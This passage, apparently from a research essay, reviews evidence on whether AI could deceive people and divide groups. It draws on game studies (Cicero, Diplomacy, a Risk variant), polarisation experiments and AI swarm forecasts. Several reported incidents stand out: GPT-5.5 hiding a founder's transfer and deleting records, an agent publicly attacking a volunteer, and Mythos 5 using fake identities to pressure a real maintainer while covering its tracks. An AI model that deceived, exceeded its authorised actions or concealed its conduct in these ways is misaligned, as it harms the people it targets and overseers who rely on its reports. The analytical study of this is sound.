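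Models can also deceive for a user who never explicitly tells them to lie. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help with the company's final payments to investors. The company's files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder. When an investor questioned the figures, GPT-5.5 wrote a friendly explanation that left out the transfer, and it later removed the entry from the records at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

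In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 went behind the founder's back and warned the investors. So a faction that wanted to use a model against its rivals might get a lot of dishonest help by making ordinary office requests, but it couldn't rely on the model not to turn against it.

Some cases have involved real people. Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer who rejected an AI agent's proposed code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

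A more thoroughly documented case came from AISI's security testing in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. In ten of these runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain and anyone can use. It looked up the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

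Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the setting was unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents acted similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

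The agent's goal came from AISI, too. It deceived people to complete a task, so the incident is not evidence that it had aims of its own. The incident matters for the strong form of the claim mainly because it shows that a difficult goal can be enough to make a model treat people as obstacles and try to trick them. The method also partly resembles political manipulation, because fake identities can make one party's demand look like the view of several independent people.

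Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had previously rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to its earlier model Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. Those tests evidently gave little warning of what the model would do with a hard task and an open internet connection.

More than one company's models have this problem. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges…* (Gooding, 2026) describes a later AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used fake accounts to try to plant harmful code, this time in simulated projects. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. These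 figures cover harmful actions in general, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in honesty.

### Whether the models are only playing a part

Bluffing at poker isn't dishonest in the ordinary sense, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that allows it. Writers on game design call this space, where normal social rules don't apply, the "magic circle". Olson and colleagues warn that models may recognise a game and act accordingly, in which case their behaviour would reveal little about what they do elsewhere. The researchers therefore set LieCraft in hospitals and police stations.

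Their results support the warning for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected 24% of the time in the fantasy version, but no more than 2% in eight of the nine others. The exception was a version about criminals, where defecting meant siding with undercover police. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite, defecting 15% of the time in the fantasy version and 88% in the one about policing, so its willingness to deceive can't have come from recognising an obvious game.

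Role-play might also explain some of the behaviour that nobody asked for. Models are trained on many stories about hackers, spies and machines that turn on their makers, and an artificial scenario may prompt them to continue one. AISI can't say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional test, and its evidence is mixed. The agent's attempt to cover its tracks doesn't settle this, because a model writing a story about a hacker would have the hacker do the same.

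However, it makes no difference to the person on the receiving end. The maintainer faced real pressure from fake accounts and would have approved real harmful code if he had given in. Other tests in 2026 show how easily actions in a supposed fiction can have real effects. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

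The explanation still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A strategist who wants a deceiver can assign the model that role. The strong form of the claim requires an AI that pursues its own aim long enough to turn many groups against each other, and a role that ends with the conversation would be too short for that. But an agent's role can outlast a conversation if it keeps records. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro began with only a short log of earlier events, but it found its previous objections in the team's chat history, took them up again and acted on them.

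## Making and switching alliances

Payne's nuclear crises had two sides, but games with three or more players let researchers study how AI systems handle alliances in which every member wants to win.

### What a third player adds

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have nothing to negotiate. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explained that in such games, a program with enough computing power can practise against itself until no opponent can beat it on average. This stops working when cooperation matters, because a program that has only played copies of itself may develop habits that don't fit what human partners expect. One program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the board game Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

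A third player also lets a player get ahead by persuading its rivals to fight each other, which is impossible in a two-player game. Suppose Red, Blue and Green have ten soldiers each, and each side loses four in a battle. If Red attacks Blue, both end up with six soldiers and Green still has ten, but if Red persuades Blue to attack Green, Red keeps its ten and its rivals have six each.

Blue can do the same arithmetic, so Red has to give it a reason to attack. Red might promise to help, offer Blue some of Green's land or claim that Green is about to strike. Green may be making Blue the same offer against Red. To succeed, Red must know what Blue believes about Green and be more convincing than Green. It may also have to do this after breaking a promise to Blue or Green.

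### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy has seven players, who represent the European powers before the First World War. The map contains 34 supply centres. Most players start with three, and the first to hold 18 wins. Each centre supports one army or fleet.

All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so a unit usually needs support from a second one to drive an enemy out. That support can come from another player, and much of the negotiation is about securing it. Each turn, the players talk in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Promises are not binding, so Germany can agree to support an English attack and then send its army elsewhere, and England finds out only when the attack fails.

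### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues built, combined a planning engine with a language model. The planning engine decided what to do, and the language model turned its decisions into messages. The process had five steps:

1. **Predict the other players.** Cicero estimated what everyone would do, given the board and its conversations with them.
2. **Choose its own orders.** It picked the orders that would do best against those predictions.
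3. **Choose what to ask for.** From the orders its conversation partner might plausibly give, it picked the ones that would help Cicero most. These could include an attack on a third player.
4. **Write a message.** A language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games wrote something that fitted both sets of orders.
5. **Filter the message.** Other programs rejected nonsense, contradictions of the plan and messages that would give useful information to an enemy.

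Cicero repeated this planning whenever it sent or received a message.

The predictions in the first step balanced self-interest against habit. For each player, Cicero looked for the strategy that maximised *u* − *λD*, where *u* is the value the player could expect from the strategy and *D* measures how far the strategy departs from what people usually do in that position after that conversation. The larger *λ* was, the closer Cicero's prediction stayed to typical human play rather than the strongest move. A player's promise changed which moves Cicero treated as typical, but Cicero could still predict a betrayal if breaking the promise was valuable enough to the player.

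Cicero also tracked who knew what. When it was arranging an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves on the assumption that the victim had not heard about the plan. The questions about Amir and Bella in the port strike require the same kind of tracking. Cicero's designers programmed this in, whereas an ordinary language model has to work out for itself who knows what.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The league did not tell players that one of them was a program, and no player's messages during the games suggested they had noticed. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

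Cicero evaluated a conversation only by its effect on the current turn's orders. It did not account for how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game, so it could coordinate with an ally but could not plan an alliance.

### Whether Cicero betrayed its allies

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, and one of its developers claimed that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published game records in *AI Deception* (2023) and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it against any invasion there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

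In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England together. It also broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, explaining that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's messages reflected the orders it was planning at that moment, and its plans could change before the turn ended, so some of its broken promises may have been accurate when it made them. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already agreed on the attack when it reassured England.

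A different feature of Cicero's design might explain it. Only Cicero's statements about the current turn had to match its plan. For later turns, it relied on a model that imitated human players, who often make promises they don't intend to keep. Cicero could therefore have misled England just as badly with a false promise about the future, without ever calculating that lying would help.

These cases show that Cicero sometimes betrayed other players, but Park and colleagues selected these cases and do not say how common betrayal was. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used software to count broken commitments in 24 new games. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. Even so, Cicero probably broke commitments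 no more often than the people it played against.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that lying has to be rare to be effective, because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again. This limits someone who meets the same few players every turn, but it matters less for an AI that can approach each faction under a new name, as Mythos 5 tried to do with the maintainer of the software project.

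People distrusted Cicero anyway. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that a program was taking part and asked them to mark messages they thought were lies. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often, telling it 273 deliberate lies in about 5,150 messages, compared with 45 in about 2,280 messages to one another. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five of those that other people told them.

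Software may eventually do better. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, so the same technology could help people resist attempts to divide them.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They first had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Some could write freely, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The most useful kind of communication gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more centres.

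Cicero then played 24 games against people and won 20. This is impressive, but less so than it sounds, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. It would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. Cicero's own plans were already recorded. An attempt succeeded if the other player then made a suggested move that they had not planned. The table shows the success rates.

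| Who was persuading | Target was a person | Target was Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because the players knew about the program and by the end of a game could usually tell which opponents it controlled. But Cicero's victories are much better evidence of tactical skill than of skill at managing people, because a player who reads the board well can join the winning side and leave it at the right time while persuading hardly anyone.

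Cicero's sister program Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without messages. According to *AI Finds A Way*, it sometimes made moves with no tactical purpose to signal cooperation.

### General-purpose models at the same board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training. The software describes the map in words, lists the legal moves and gives each model a private diary. In the main test, each model under study played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small free model. Games stopped at game year 1925 if nobody had won.

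Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best, though their relations with opponents were very different. After each round of talks, every player rated its relationship with each of the others, from enemy to ally. These ratings usually fall as a player's army grows, but o3 kept the others friendly even when its army was large. Anyone trying to prevent a coalition against them needs this skill, because the strongest player is the natural target for everyone else.

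Alliances may also have held o3 back. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 points in games with them, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. With so few games, though, the difference between the two leads may also be due to chance.

The most striking anecdotes come from 2025 exhibition games between different companies' models. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) describes one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed about to win. o3 led a coalition to stop Germany while secretly protecting it from elimination, then changed course and won. Protecting Germany would have made sense because the other players had a reason to follow o3 only while Germany remained a threat. In another game, o3 told different players different stories for more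 than 40 game years. For example, it assured Germany that they were allies while arranging Germany's downfall.

Anthropic's Claude models tended to seek peace in Diplomacy, even when this meant certain defeat. On Every's *AI Diplomacy* page, Duffy describes them as stubborn about it. But they did not show this preference in every game. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that had played Diplomacy, often went further than it had announced.

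These examples show that a general-purpose model could use divide and rule without Cicero's planning engine. They are highlights from dozens of games, though, so they don't show how often o3 schemed or how often scheming led to a win. The opponents were also easy targets because they failed to share information with each other for 40 game years.

Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises more systematically for four other models, using a language model as the judge. On average, the share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think the models keep the promises that require them to give up the least. Incompetence could also explain some of the pattern, because the judge counted a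 failure to act as a broken promise. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires writing a correct order, and the models in the benchmark got 6 to 14% of their orders wrong.

In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues (2025) describe how Kimi K2's behaviour changed with its opponent. As France, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy moved its armies as demanded, but later invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave up Constantinople under threats from o3, although it could probably have defended the city. Kimi K2 then gave o3 information about the other players after o3 had eliminated it. Gemini's behaviour in So Long Sucker also changed with its opponents.

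One of their experiments came close to testing divide and rule directly. It began late in a game, when all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve their attitude, using a method such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Its instructions also suggested turning them against each other. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all six other powers.

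An attempt counted as a success if the power it targeted no longer rated Turkey as an enemy. Lies worked about 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had almost no effect. A fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time, but people are unlikely to fall for that trick, so this result mainly concerns alliances between AI agents. The researchers did not report whether the six other powers' attitudes to one another changed, so the results don't show whether Turkey divided them.

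### Choosing partners and talking to them

Before models can manipulate an alliance, they need to recognise which alliances will last. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents sort themselves into teams in 2,400 trials. They counted a result as stable if no agent preferred to switch teams on its own. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of the results were stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through comparing the possible teams raised it to 73.2%.

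The mathematical analysis suggests that an alliance's stability depends more on whether its members choose consistently than on whether they choose well. An alliance can survive a member who always misjudges its own interests in the same way, but a member whose preference changes each time someone asks is more dangerous and would be an obvious target for an outsider.

However, this was a test of teamwork with no rivalry. Each team's value was its members' combined skills minus a penalty for coordination, and no agent gained by misleading another. The penalty was so high that, by the paper's formula, each of the three agents in its worked example would do best alone. The models are also old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current systems would handle a political coalition.

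How a player talks to its partners may matter as much as which ones it chooses. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted the messages in human games into eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and passing on information about a third player. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were modest, ranging from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, with 0.18 for passing on information about third players. Success may also have caused some of the talking, because other players want to negotiate with someone who is doing well.

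Li and colleagues then had three small models write replies at 1,000 points in these games. All three wrote differently from people, particularly in how they reassured their partners and shared personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining ground made the models' style more human. But the models wrote only single exchanges rather than playing full games, so it is unclear whether the change would have helped them win.

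### Cooperate to Compete

Tactical calculation matters so much in Diplomacy that it can hide differences in social skill. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game designed to make negotiation matter more. It is a variant of the conquest board game Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Ten territories form four regions in the corners of the board, and the other two control movement between opposite corners.

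Each player's secret objective is to hold two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two of the four players must want the same pair, but players don't know which of the others are their direct competitors. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

A player starts each turn by placing two new troops, plus two more for each region it fully controls. It can then attack neighbours, with dice deciding the battles, or move troops between its own territories. It can also give up to two troops to another player and start one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players cannot attack on their first turn. They can make deals, but nothing enforces them.

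Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The opponents came from a pool of six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers then replaced the human with a randomly chosen model and replayed the same 82 starting positions, and did the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
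|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to give troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |

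The paper reports in one passage that people closed 83.5% of their negotiations, but its introduction and full results table give 73.5%.

People did much better than the average model and about as well as Gemini. Most were beginners, since they played about two games each, so an experienced player might well beat all six models. The human players' main advantage seems to have been hard bargaining. They turned down more deals than the models did and received far more promises of troops than they gave. The models were often generous to opponents who were trying to beat them, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be helpful.

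Gemini was the only model that was a significantly more reliable partner than people. The gap between people and the average model could easily be due to chance, so O'Neill and colleagues overstate the result when they call people significantly less reliable than the models.

Nobody had instructed the models to deceive in these games, but they were told that deals were not binding, and the negotiation tool was called "collude", so deception may have looked like part of the game. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the models' private explanations and judged whether they had lied, misled or hidden something important. People gave no such explanations, so there is no human figure for comparison.

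Gemini deceived in more negotiations than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. A player can do both by hiding its real objective while keeping the deals it makes. Keeping small promises may make the larger deception easier. Anyone who judged Gemini only by its kept promises would have trusted it more than most players.

The researchers then changed the models' instructions and tested each change from 162 starting positions.

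| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiate with one partner throughout | 16.7% |
| Propose deals that favour yourself | 30.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

A model's wins fell by almost half when it could not negotiate, so negotiation mattered much more here than it had for Cicero. Sticking to one partner also seemed to hurt, though that difference could be due to chance. Telling models to deceive raised the share of negotiations in which they did so from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements they kept fell only from 71% to 62%.

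Asking for better terms or for troops worked almost as well as deception. None of these results would remain significant after a strict statistical correction for testing five changes. All the opponents in this experiment were models, which accept nearly every deal. People who reject a quarter of deals and bargain over many of the rest might be harder to deceive.

### Turning one player against another

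O'Neill and colleagues describe one game in which a player, Yellow, set two others, Blue and Green, against each other. On turn 3, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted. It then allied with both Blue and Green, and on turn 6 it persuaded Blue to attack Green.

Blue later betrayed Yellow as well. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue on turn 7, although its private explanations show that it had not. By turn 14, Yellow had restored the alliance and was benefiting from Blue's support, and on turn 17 it betrayed Blue and won.

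Yellow needed several of the abilities that the strong form of the claim requires. It had to predict what Blue would accept, deceive both allies and choose when to leave each of them. It also influenced what its rivals believed and spoke to each of them separately, as the outsider in the stag hunt could. If Blue and Green had compared what Yellow told them, the plan might have failed on turn 6.

However, the researchers chose this game as an illustration, and they don't report how often anything like it happened. They could probably find out, because their software already extracted every agreement to attack a third player and the game logs recorded who attacked whom afterwards. Comparing the two would show how often an agreement was followed by an attack, though some of those attacks would have happened anyway. Asking players for their plans before they negotiate, as Wongkamjan and colleagues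 did, would help to identify those. Other researchers can't make this comparison for the human games, because O'Neill and colleagues are withholding that data to protect the participants' privacy.

Even a full count would leave out the most important case, in which a model turns two people against each other. Each game had only one human player, so a model could turn that person only against another model. Cicero's league games had several human players, and its proposal that Germany attack England is an example of a program trying to set one person against another. Nobody has counted how often Cicero made such proposals or how often they worked.

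## Widening splits within groups of people

Board games are poor evidence of whether AI can drive people apart outside a game. A few experiments have tested whether AI can change relations between real people, such as whom they talk to and how warmly they feel towards the other side. Relations can change even if opinions don't. The dockers and the crane drivers, for example, might stop meeting without changing their views on the company's pay offer.

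### Suggesting what group members write

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment in which 557 people discussed controversial political topics, such as immigration, in small online groups. The experiment had 60 sessions of four rounds each. After every round, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. In 40 of the sessions, GPT-4o suggested a new message to each participant whenever someone in the group posted. Participants could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

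In half of these 40 sessions, the model based its suggestions only on the participant's own stance. It was instructed to reinforce that stance "even if it is divisive" and not to seek compromise. In the other half, it also considered the other members' stances, and was instructed to acknowledge their points and find common ground while staying consistent with the participant's view. On immigration, for example, one suggestion based only on the participant's stance dismissed "fear-driven narratives". Another, which also considered the other members' stances, agreed that children's safety was important before adding that migrants could enrich the community.

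The main outcome was stance assortativity, the correlation between the stances of people who share a group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that like-minded people are grouped together more. Suppose four people support a proposal, four oppose it, and the eight form two groups of four.

| First group | Second group | Stance assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for | 4 against | 1 |
| 3 for, 1 against | 1 for, 3 against | 0 |
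| 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 2 against | −0.33 |

An even mix scores below zero because each person then shares a group with one ally and two opponents.

With group-aware suggestions, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds. In the example, that would be about 40% of the way from three-to-one groups to evenly mixed ones. Without suggestions, assortativity stayed level or rose slightly. Own-stance suggestions had no clear effect on assortativity, but they made the distance between the groups' stances grow about 2.7 times as fast as it did without suggestions.

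One possible explanation for groups moving apart without becoming more like-minded is that a large mixed group formed alongside a few small, one-sided ones. The large group would contain most of the pairs, so it would keep assortativity down, while the small groups would increase the average distance between groups. Participants with own-stance suggestions also gained conversation partners faster, which fits this explanation. However, the distance between groups was only a supporting measure, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in assortativity.

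None of the sessions tested an AI that was trying to divide people. The own-stance instructions allowed division, but they were meant to imitate ordinary personalised assistants, which help users say what they already think. The result suggests that such assistants could push groups apart as a side effect, but it doesn't show how far a deliberate attempt would push them.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, while about a third left their group after each round. Groups became more mixed because people chose different groups. Those that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse in the next round, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not directly control the tone of the conversations.

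Many participants hardly used the AI, and about 18% of those with own-stance suggestions and 26% of those with group-aware ones never sent a suggestion. But the people who relied on it most also sent the most messages, so a minority could shape a whole group's discussion. Someone who wanted to influence a union's group chat might therefore need to reach only its most talkative members.

Advice alone did not have the same effect. In another 20 sessions with 154 people, the screen always showed a reminder to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. Conversations became slightly more positive, but the groups did not become more mixed. Huq and colleagues suggest that the AI helped because it turned general advice into words that people could send immediately.

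The participants were strangers who could change groups with a click. Members of a real faction have careers, friendships and money at stake. A docker who dislikes the tone of a union meeting can't quickly switch to another union, but he might stop attending, which this experiment could not measure.

### Choosing what people see and discuss

An AI can also affect relations between people without writing anything. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight signs of hostility, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted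 as hostile.

A browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one set of participants. For another set, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each set had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
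| Posts moved or added per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party after a week | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Both changes in warmth are small and only just distinguishable from zero. Piccardi and colleagues note that feelings towards the other party in the United States have taken three years or more to change by as much. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed, but these effects had faded by the final survey. About three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

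This is direct evidence that the same tool can either warm or cool people's feelings, since half of the experiment deliberately increased exposure to divisive posts. Cooling those feelings took a much smaller change to the feed than warming them did. Dividing people may therefore be easier than reconciling them, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Democrats and Republicans were hostile to each other long before the experiment. Splitting people who are on the same side is a different task, and one way to start is to find questions they disagree about. Deng, Wang and colleagues tried to find such questions using everyday moral dilemmas in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (2026).

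Researchers had 200 people each answer yes or no to 300 dilemmas. They used the answers to train a general model of the participants' judgments, based on BERT, a small language model, then adapted a copy to each participant. The copies were poor predictors, matching their own participant's answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the general model.

The researchers then selected dilemmas on which the models of two people gave different answers, and posed them to those two people. For comparison, they used dilemmas selected by a model without this training. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and gives the share of all dilemmas that split the pair as predicted.

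| Dilemmas selected by | Pair disagreed | Disagreements that went the predicted way | Split as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37% | 48% | 18% |
| Models of the two people | 43% | 77% | 33% |

The trained models increased disagreement only slightly. They were much better at predicting who would take which side, while the untrained model did no better than chance. With such predictions, an outsider who could influence the agenda of a joint strike committee could raise a question likely to split it, already knowing which members to approach afterwards.

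Deng and colleagues overstate their method when they describe it as manipulating human behaviour. The models found disagreements that probably existed already, and the experiment did not measure whether the two people liked or trusted each other less afterwards. The paper also doesn't state how many people took part in this final stage, and in one place it describes the comparison dilemmas as random. Even so, the models nearly doubled the share of predicted splits despite being weak. Someone looking for divisive questions needs only a few good ones and can ignore the cases where the prediction is uncertain.

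### AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to divide people by posing as members of their own communities. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues made this forecast in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Nick Bostrom and several researchers who study online influence. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight.

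The proposed mechanism has three parts:

- **Infiltration.** The agents map who is connected to whom and find communities that are open to influence. They adopt the local slang and concerns, gain followers and may stay for a long time.
- **False consensus.** Many accounts that seem independent express the same view. People often judge what to think by what their peers appear to think, so they may adopt the view themselves and repeat it.
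- **Continual testing.** The agents try out many versions of a message, see which get the best response and spread those. With enough feedback, a swarm might run millions of these small tests.

A false consensus may create the impression that people on both sides already agree. It becomes divisive when the agents give each community a different picture of the world, which Schroeder and colleagues call "segmented realities". In the port strike, fake dockers could complain in the dockers' forum that the crane drivers were about to settle, while fake crane drivers said the same about the dockers in the crane drivers' forum. Each union would think it was hearing from its own members. Each would then think the other less likely to resist, which is what the outsider in the stag hunt needs. Human-run influence operations have already posted on both sides of a dispute, and a swarm could make this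 cheaper and harder to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". They note that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this weakness to human operators being expensive and slow, which AI would reduce. It is less clear that AI would get the content to a wide audience.

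There is some evidence for individual parts of the mechanism. For instance, Mythos 5 created several identities to pressure a software maintainer, though the maintainer still refused. There is little evidence on whole groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the share of AI agents in a group from none to 75%. But the participants were agreeing on how to describe abstract shapes, and people are probably more stubborn about political loyalties. The condition with the most agents also included only six people.

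Schroeder and colleagues doubt that swarms run by well-meaning groups would cancel out malicious ones, partly because online platforms tend to reward outrage and partly because honest groups would not use deception or impersonation. The first reason is open to question, since hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The second is more convincing, because a false consensus works only if people don't know it is false.

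After union members learn that some of their colleagues were fake, they may start to doubt the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome being exposed for this reason. A union can reduce the risk by checking people's identities before admitting them, which is much harder for a loose political movement with no membership list.

### Simulated societies

Other researchers have studied division in groups made up only of AI agents. This lets them run experiments that would be unethical with people, such as convincing one group that another is about to attack it. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) built a virtual town of 25 agents in two groups. They led some agents to perceive the other group as a threat to their safety and resources, and others to perceive it as a threat to their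 values and traditions.

Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts more than threats to values did. When agents felt both, the threat to values added almost nothing to the hostility. Hateful talk did not predict later hostile acts, while peaceful contact between the groups predicted fewer of them. If people behave similarly, an outsider trying to turn dockers against another group would be more likely to succeed by making them fear for their jobs than by insulting their traditions.

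In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran 30-turn conversations in which one agent tried to make another's beliefs more extreme. The targets played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey. The persuading agent was more successful when it strengthened a belief the target already considered important than when it promoted one the target considered unimportant. Similarly, in the petition experiments with real people, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

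However, these simulations are much weaker evidence about people than the experiments above. In the virtual town, the software kept feeding agents statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", so nobody had to persuade them of anything. Abdurahman and colleagues also chose Mistral models because ChatGPT and Claude tend to suppress hostility, so the amount of conflict depended partly on the choice of model.

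The radicalisation study has a different problem, which is that its agents may not have reacted as people would. One measure of radicalisation was willingness to go to war for a belief, and that willingness rose. But the "important" beliefs included the idea that time outdoors is good for people's health, which few people would go to war for. The agents may only have been continuing a heated conversation in a plausible way. Some of them also confused supporters of a belief with its opponents. Seckin and colleagues state that the study is about how vulnerable AI agents are and is not meant to show how vulnerable people are.

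Results can also depend on how researchers write the characters. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) identifies this writing as a cause of polarization in such simulations. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which added varying shares of extremist agents to a simulated population, treats its agents as only approximate stand-ins for people. Simulations like these can suggest what to test on people. They become more directly relevant if factions start letting AI agents negotiate for them, because an outsider could then try to manipulate the agents.

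### AI as a mediator

The best-known evidence that AI can bring people together comes from the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements that might represent the whole group, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system selects a draft that is likely to get broad support, participants criticise it, and the system revises it.

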